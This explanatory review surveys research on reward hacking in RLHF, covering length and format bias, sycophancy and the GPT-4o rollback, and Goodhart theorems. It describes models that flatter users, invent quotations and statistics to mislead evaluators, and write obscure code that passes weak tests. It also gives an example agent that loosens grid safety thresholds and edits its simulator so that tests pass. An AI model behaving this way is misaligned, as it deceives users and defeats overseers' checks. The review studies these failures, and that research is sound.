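The learned reward models did no better than a token count. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain this. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on length did, but won only about half the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target length by adding descriptive detail. If so, the extra length was partly useful, and the KL penalty helped more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

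Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, only slightly better than chance. Yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. Singhal and colleagues followed the model's predictions during training and found that it scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. The pairs it learned to predict confidently were mostly those in which the longer answer had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

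The reward model turned a weak tendency in the labels into a strong one, which fits the flawed-proxy view. A defender of the coarse-label view could reply that length was the easiest quality to learn from choices between whole answers, and that more specific labels would have made other qualities easier to learn.

Singhal and colleagues also rebalanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation with length disappeared, and the new policy beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons even though its answers were only a little over half as long. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing, and on RLCD the correlation barely changed.

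Length bias can favour shorter answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports that standard reward models for mathematics gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions.

### Bold text, lists, emojis and links

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) extended this work to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took answers containing a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and compared how various models judged the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, with links in 87%, with emojis in 87% and with lists in 76%. One widely used open reward model preferred the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs but the version with emojis in only 15%.

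People voting on a public site for comparing chatbots also favoured answers with bold text and lists. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, though the winners may have been better in other ways. People did not appear to share GPT-4's bias toward emojis and links, so at least some format bias comes from using models as judges.

A small amount of data was enough to bias a reward model toward lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a dataset of about 71,600 comparisons, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added roughly 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one, and the figure rose to 77.5%. The same share of bold-text pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. As the example with twenty sentences would suggest,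 a reward model learns quickly from pairs that isolate one difference, even when they teach it a bias.

Policies trained on the biased rewards used more bold text and lists. The increase was largest with PPO and with online DPO, in which the reward model keeps judging new answers from the current policy. Policies trained with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of answers, with the same number of judgements, exploited the biases less. This fits the idea that policies find a reward model's mistakes through repeated sampling.

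Deleting every pair with formatted text removed 57% of the data and weakened the reward model. Zhang and colleagues had more success training a reward model with two outputs, one meant to capture the effect of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5% with almost no loss of accuracy on other comparisons.

But fixing one bias at a time may make others worse. *Reward Bias Substitution (2026)* argues that features such as length and formatting correlate with one another and partly indicate quality, so suppressing one redirects optimisation towards the rest. Zhang and colleagues found a likely example in a version of the open reward model described above that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Baldo and colleagues instead use penalties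 that change during training.

### Editing the reward model directly

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove several biases at once without retraining. They first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to contain one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students then reviewed the pairs. The flaws include invented authorities, missing steps in an argument, agreement with a user's mistaken view, and the removal of necessary caveats. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark, and their hacked answers are either off topic or polished but wrong.

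Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, chose the good answer over the hacked one in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs. Accuracy was far lower on some types of pairs. When the hacked answer differed by leaving out caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time. The largest model did worse overall than two of the smaller ones, which came from a different developer, so size alone does not ensure a robust reward model.

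HARVE changes only the final layer, which computes the score from the network's internal or "hidden" state, h, using a fixed list of weights, w:

r = w · h

For each of its three or four worst categories of professional-domain flaw, Liu and colleagues collected the training pairs in which the reward model had wrongly preferred the hacked answer. They subtracted the good answer's hidden state from the hacked one's and averaged the results, which gave a direction associated with that kind of mistake. Several directions together span a subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace, the edited weights are

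w_new = w − αPw

where α sets the strength of the edit. For each direction v used in the edit, w_new · v = (1 − α)(w · v). If hacked answers had outscored good ones by 0.6 points on average in the pairs that defined v, they would tie at α = 1 and trail by 0.15 points at α = 1.25. This helps explain why the best settings for the eight models, chosen on separate validation data, all lay between 1.1 and 2.5. At those strengths, the edited model penalises the patterns it used to reward.

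Liu and colleagues report that the edit raised the share of correct choices in the targeted categories by an average of 21.1 percentage points, but their detailed results for the eight models imply an average closer to 24. The edit also far outperformed fine-tuning on the same examples. Accuracy in the other categories rose for five models and fell by up to 1.9 points for three, although Liu and colleagues describe a rise for all eight in the text. On a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, seven models improved and the eighth hardly changed.

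There were only about twenty pairs of examples per category, even before selecting the ones that fooled the model. That so few were enough suggests that the hidden states already differed between good answers and hacked ones, and that the final layer weighted the difference wrongly. This supports the flawed-proxy view. But each pair isolated a single flaw that a lawyer could recognise. This made the pairs much more informative than ordinary rankings, so part of the improvement came from better labels.

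Liu and colleagues never trained a policy on an edited reward model. Their benchmark fixes the answers in advance, whereas a policy would go on searching for new answers that score too highly.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether better judges lead to better policies. Their judges were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The judges were trained on the choices of a 32-billion-parameter gold model, which had been trained on Reddit votes. Each judge was then used to train a policy through online DPO.

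Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave only verdicts, increasing the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak Elo rating from 1488 to 1719, as measured by the gold model. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result on reward model size.

Accuracy was a less reliable guide to policy quality. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed pairs of human-written stories at every size, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons they produced policies with lower peak ratings. Within a single training run, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. The policy trained on the rebalanced Stack data shows the same pattern, since its reward model was less accurate than the standard one (61.9% against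 70%). Tien and colleagues had already shown with their spinning robot arm that accuracy on fixed comparisons does not guarantee a good policy.

The gold ratings are also open to doubt, so the advantage of verdict-only judges is uncertain. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a policy opened with the same line. The gold model also came from the same family as the judges and gave only verdicts, which may have favoured verdict-only judges. When a different model compared a sample of stories from the two kinds of policy, the policies trained by verdict-only judges won just 42 of 80 comparisons.

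### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. Moderate optimisation improved the win rate, but allowing a larger KL divergence lowered it again. With loose KL limits, the policies often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data.

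Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but the quadratic in d that they had found for best-of-n fitted about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO does fit an implicit reward model, the quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in its loss. DPO fits this quantity to the same labels that would train a separate reward model, so it can learn the same shortcuts. Implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones, according to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

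PPO goes wrong by sampling new answers that the reward model overrates. Ordinary DPO never samples new answers, but it can go wrong because its loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A, and no rater has judged a third answer, C. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the DPO loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives them 50% each as for one that gives them 1% each and C the remaining 98%. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

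A version of DPO with a length correction still overoptimised, so the policy must have been exploiting more than length. Model size made more difference than the correction. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, although both learned from the same labels.

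## The view that the people giving the rankings are the limit

A reward model that predicted every rater's choice perfectly would still score the friendly answer about stale bread above the correct one, because the rater preferred it. Some researchers therefore think the main problem is the raters, who tend to like agreement, confidence and polish and often lack the time to check a long answer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a person rates it, and what score it gets in training. Better reward models narrow the gap between the score and the rating, but not the gap between the rating and correctness. It is also harder to notice when a model exploits the second gap, because developers who read samples of the output can make the same mistakes as the raters.

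### Whether raters reward agreement

The best-studied example is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

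Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which response won. But no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses were also more likely to win.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They showed crowdworkers two replies, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers could not look anything up and, as far as the researchers knew, did not hold the misconceptions, so the experiment tested whether a persuasive argument could fool them more than it tested whether they liked flattery. The reward model used to train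 Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues found, for example, that a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem less often under best-of-n sampling but increasingly often during reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

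A newer study finds a weaker preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which it was less agreeable. The margin was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two chatbots' answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

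Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. On false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These differences suggest that sycophancy depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

A reward model could still learn the wrong lesson from sound labels, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model trained on them may learn that agreement is good in general. That would be the kind of misplaced credit the coarse-label view predicts. The researchers did not train any models on the human labels, so they could not measure how often this happens.

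### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a policy agree with false beliefs more often. Take a prompt in which the user wrongly says that bread keeps best in the fridge. Let p be the share of the original policy's responses that agree. As before, the best policy reweights each response by exp(r/β). Let m₁ be the average of this factor over the agreeing responses and m₀ its average over the corrections. The share of agreeing responses then changes by

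p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If 20% of responses agree at first, and each scores 0.5 points more than each correction, the share rises to 40% with β = 0.5 and to 65% with β = 0.25. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the original policy almost never agrees with the false belief. This is true for moderate rewards, but when the reward advantage is large compared with β, even rare responses can become common, as with the stock phrase that spread from one answer in 1,000 to 29%.

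When optimisation is weak, agreement grows only if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. Under stronger optimisation, a few responses with unusually high scores can reverse the direction of change. Suppose 20% of responses initially agree. Corrections all score 0, while 95% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and the other 5% score 2, so agreeing responses score lower on average. With weak optimisation (β = 2), their share falls very slightly, but with stronger optimisation (β = 0.5), it rises to about 46%. A developer who tested the policy after light training would see no sign of this rise.

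The next step is to trace the reward gap back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction can reveal which of the two raters favour. If P is the probability that the agreeing response wins such a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the average reward gap equals

average of log(P / (1 − P))

taken over pairs of one agreeing response and one correction. It is therefore not enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. If the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.09, and weak optimisation reduces agreement. Strong rejection of a few egregious responses can outweigh a mild taste for agreement elsewhere. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters badly, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the error before it guarantees a gap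 in favour of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it can seem kinder or because they may share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

To examine the reward models, they took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply, and instructed a model to write 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. The team then applied best-of-n sampling to another model's responses. Agreement rose with n on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others. That pattern is mathematically likely, but it shows that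 scores for one model's responses can predict how another model will change. More optimisation therefore made the policy less sycophantic on most of these prompts. However, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic across all the prompts than the version before PPO.

As a correction, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β log(m₁ / m₀))

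In the first bread example, a λ of 0.5 cancels the reward advantage, so the policy agrees as often as it did before training. Among all policies that agree no more often than the original, this one stays closest in KL divergence to the policy that uncorrected training would produce, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. But the penalty requires a detector for false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, perhaps by endorsing the belief only implicitly. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

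### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it started to withdraw the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also believed that user feedback had probably amplified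 the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

A thumbs-up is a label on a whole response from the person who wrote the prompt, so it is the kind of feedback Shapira and colleagues would expect to be most biased. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much that signal contributed.

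The tests before release provide stronger evidence that human approval was part of the problem. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive reactions. A reward model that matched those reactions exactly would have given the update high scores too.

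Using a language model as the judge does not necessarily avoid this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, which they had chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", which nobody had asked for. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each set of criteria, and another copy against criteria favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The gap was small but had grown throughout training, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction varied.

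### When raters cannot check the answer

Raters can prefer sycophantic responses even when they know better. Wen and colleagues instead studied raters who were trying to find the right answer but had too little time. The study used two tasks with known solutions. In QuALITY, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a text of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem.

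They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

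Thirty-five people experienced in close reading then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
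| Wrong answers approved before PPO | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after PPO | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The increases in false positives reported in the abstract, 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. In relative terms, people approved about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after PPO.

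The reading model had learned to invent more convincing quotations and statistics and to argue consistently for one choice. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which people found hard to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test these people wrote. Models that Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness misled people far less. They also tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. Such probes had worked well on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here the probe did little better than guessing.

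However, the experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for their ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found that both reward models for the reading task scored arguments without seeing the text, so they could reward little except plausibility. The policy saw only the beginning of the text, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases, so it could hardly learn to be right.

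Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena reward. They gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but when they used Llama 3.1 with the text still missing, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, though it hardly improved. The choice of model or one of the smaller changes must therefore have mattered too.

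They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as a realistic imitation of judges who cannot read everything. Reading 5,000 tokens at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes, so judges with three minutes do face a similar problem. But a developer would normally give the reward model the text. The results show that rewarding plausibility can produce persuasive errors, but they are much weaker evidence that standard RLHF usually produces them.

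### Close comparisons and hidden differences

When raters split evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model treats the answers as equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one may be much better for a reason that few raters notice. Xing writes the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer as

log-odds = d + a × Δ

where Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would see after careful thought, and a is the attention that this comparison receives. The term d covers everything that sways a rater regardless of Δ, such as format or the order of the answers.

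Suppose d = 0 and the first answer is better by 2 points. At a = 1, raters choose it 88% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right about 96% of the time. At a = 0.1, they choose it only 55% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time. Three careful comparisons are roughly as reliable as 270 hurried ones, so it would be better to collect the careful ones even if each took ten times as long.

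The reason is that the information in a label depends on the square of the rater's attention, a. If raters choose the first answer with probability q, and a and d are known, the Fisher information about Δ (a measure of how precisely a label can determine it) is a² × q(1 − q). When the vote is nearly even, halving attention therefore cuts the information to a quarter. Xing proves that the number of labels any method needs to tell which answer is better grows at least in proportion to 1/(a²Δ²), so no number of labels is enough when attention is zero.

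When d is not zero, most hurried raters can favour the worse answer. Suppose the friendly answer about bread is 2 points worse than the correct one, but its tone gives it d = 0.5. Careful raters (a = 1) choose the friendly answer 18% of the time, while hurried raters (a = 0.1) choose it 57% of the time. A developer cannot tell from the choices alone which situation they are in, because many combinations of d, a and Δ predict the same votes.

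Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority of raters is right in every comparison. In an example adapted from Xing, answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious beside B. With equal numbers of each comparison, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, which puts B above A. A policy trained on these scores would move towards the second-best answer.

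Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could produce it, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is unlikely to be noise (p = 0.008). But pooling different voters and prompts can also create cycles, and Xing does not claim to have shown that limited attention caused the excess.

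### Whether marking passages would help

Asking raters to mark good and bad passages can help if it makes them notice more, or if it separates judgements that a single choice mixes. A rater who knows that bread goes stale faster in the fridge may still choose a friendlier answer that recommends keeping it there. Marking passages would let that rater reward the tone and penalise the tip. In Xing's terms, a question about accuracy alone should shrink d. Wu and colleagues' results fit this, since their reward model for missing information predicted its labels better than their overall preference model predicted its own.

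Asking raters to mark parts of a response is less promising when they cannot recognise the error. One of Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. If asked to highlight the best evidence, this evaluator would presumably have highlighted those statistics. Training on that highlight would have concentrated the credit on the fabrication, rather than spreading it across the argument as training on the whole answer would.

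Marking passages also probably doesn't make people check much more. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, it increased the time per pair by less than a tenth, and annotators seldom marked the same passages. Wen and colleagues asked only whether each answer was correct and left open whether more detailed feedback would be less affected by misleading answers. Their materials would suit a direct test in which some evaluators mark passages before judging and others only judge. Both groups would get the same wrong answers and the same three minutes.

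## The view that any imperfect reward fails under enough optimisation

If Goodhart's law holds for every imperfect reward, then more specific labels, larger reward models and more careful raters only delay the failure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. Several groups have since proved theorems about the law under very different assumptions, and some of these theorems count against the view that every imperfect reward fails under enough optimisation.

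### Three answers and a theorem

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could lead a policy astray at all. Write J(π) for the average reward that policy π earns. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_gold(π) > J_gold(π′)

A proxy reward and a gold reward are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable.

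Take three policies, each of which always gives the same answer about stale bread:

| Answer | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and correct | 3 | 2 |
| Friendly, with the fridge tip | 2 | 3 |

Switching from the terse answer to the correct one raises both the proxy reward and the gold reward. Switching from the correct answer to the friendly one raises the proxy reward by another point but lowers the gold reward by a point, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

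Suppose a better reward model gives the friendly answer 2 points, the same as the correct one. Switching between any two of the three policies then never raises one reward while lowering the other, but the rewards are still hackable because a language model can mix its answers. A policy that gives the correct answer 90% of the time and the terse one 10% of the time earns a gold reward of 2.8 and a proxy reward of 1.9. Switching from that mixture to always giving the friendly answer raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the gold reward to 2.

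Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant, provided the set of policies contains an open set. This condition roughly means that some policy can shift its probabilities slightly in any direction and stay in the set. The proof depends on average reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action. The result still holds for the subset of policies that already do well on the proxy, because that subset also contains an open set. It also holds for span-level feedback, since a sum of scores for passages is still a reward function.

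Language models don't quite meet the theorem's condition. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible contexts, so it can't adjust its probabilities independently in every context, and the policies it can represent contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without open subsets, and a simplified reward is safe in some of them but not in others. Still, there is no obvious reason for a real network's policies to avoid every reversal.

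A more serious limitation is that the theorem only proves that a harmful switch exists, and training may never make it. The definition even counts excellent policies that the proxy underrates, however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Why the gold reward tends to rise first

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. With three possible answers, a policy is a point in a triangle with one answer at each corner, and each reward rises fastest in a particular direction. For the two rewards in the table, these directions are 60 degrees apart.

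The policy starts in the middle of the triangle, where each answer has a probability of one third and both rewards average 2. The proxy rises fastest when probability shifts from the terse answer to the friendly one and the correct answer's probability stays the same. This also raises the gold reward, which reaches 2.33 when the terse answer has disappeared. The policy is then at the edge of the triangle, where the proxy can rise further only if the friendly answer replaces the correct one, and the gold reward falls back to 2.

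In problems with many steps, the triangle becomes a polytope, a many-sided shape. Each point in it represents how often a policy takes each action in each situation. When training reaches a boundary, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the gold reward. The proxy reward also rises less and less per unit of distance, so the path turns further from its original direction and the gold reward becomes more likely to fall.

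Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated problems, such as grid worlds, with randomly generated rewards. The gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They call the effect pervasive, but in about four out of five experiments, maximising an imperfect proxy caused no such fall. The percentage is weak evidence about language models, because their reward errors are not random.

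They also derived a rule for stopping training before the gold reward falls. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triangle, the gain per unit of distance is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, and the threshold is 1.22, so training stops exactly at the peak. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a fall in every possible gold reward within the angle, not just the actual one.

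Nobody knows θ for a language model. It would also be awkward to measure, because the angle weights every possible response equally and almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish.

### When the error is only noise

A proxy can be imperfect and still safe to optimise without limit. Suppose the proxy score U of a response is its quality V plus an error X, and that V and X are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the average quality of responses with a proxy score of u:

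average of V given u = mean of V + (u − mean of U) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If quality and error have equal variance, on average half of any gain in the proxy reward is real improvement and half is error. Responses that score 4 points above average are then 2 points better on average. The gold reward never falls, even though the two rewards are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

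The same holds for a policy trained with a KL penalty. As before, the best policy reweights each response by exp(u/β). If V and X both have mean 0 and variance 1, this raises average quality by 1/β and the average proxy score by 2/β. With β = 0.5, average quality rises by 2 and the average proxy score rises by 4.

A short calculation shows what would have to go wrong. For any proxy, as β shrinks, the best policy for a given prompt satisfies

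slope of average quality against 1/β = covariance of U and V under that policy

Quality therefore rises for as long as higher proxy scores go with higher quality among the responses the policy currently writes. The covariance equals Var(V) + Cov(V, X). With independent errors the second term is zero, so the slope stays positive as long as quality varies at all. For quality to fall, the proxy must overrate worse responses so strongly that the second term outweighs the first. In the example with three answers, this happens at a β of about 1, where the gold reward peaks at 2.15. (Its peak is lower than in the triangle because the KL penalty leads the policy along a different path.)

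### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Errors can also be independent of quality but occasionally very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied proxy scores with heavy tails, meaning the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They proved that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

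Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. Then one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, yet its KL divergence is only 0.15. A policy that writes responses scoring above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0024. With light tails, moving to more extreme scores does not reduce the divergence in this way. If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), both policies have a divergence of about 10.

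When the huge scores come from errors and quality has light tails, average quality barely changes, since nearly all responses are the same as before. The policy ends up no better than the original, but not necessarily worse. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They proved only that such policies exist. With PPO or GRPO, a policy would normally have to sample one of the extreme responses before an update could reinforce it.

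Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and they measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors.

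Kwa and colleagues also proved that average quality grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided that errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and that quality has no upper limit. Yet the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because a reward model's errors depend on quality.

Such errors can cause a fall even when they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but for responses with a quality between −1 and 1 it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. Among responses with a proxy score of at least 1, average quality is 0.74. Among those with a score of at least 4, it is only 0.32, because almost all of them are mediocre responses with a lucky error. (At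 far higher scores the average climbs back towards 1, not to 0 as the paper has it.)

For language models, independence is the assumption that matters most, and it probably fails. The errors from bold text and length aren't random, because a policy can add either to any response, and too much of either makes the response worse.

### Very large spaces of outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the strongest case for inevitable failure. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, not actions. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code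 still passes.

A designer could patch either fault after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The upper point is the performance of an agent that acts at random, such as a robot that falls over and does little harm. The lower point is that of an expert agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences, which may rearrange the world into something useless. A follow-up from the same team, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), uses the value of deploying no agent as the upper point, so that a catastrophe means undoing benefits people already had.

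Their main theorem gives the least information about the gold reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips, one with a probability of heads equal to the safety threshold and the other with a probability close to the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, and a preference label supplies at most one bit.

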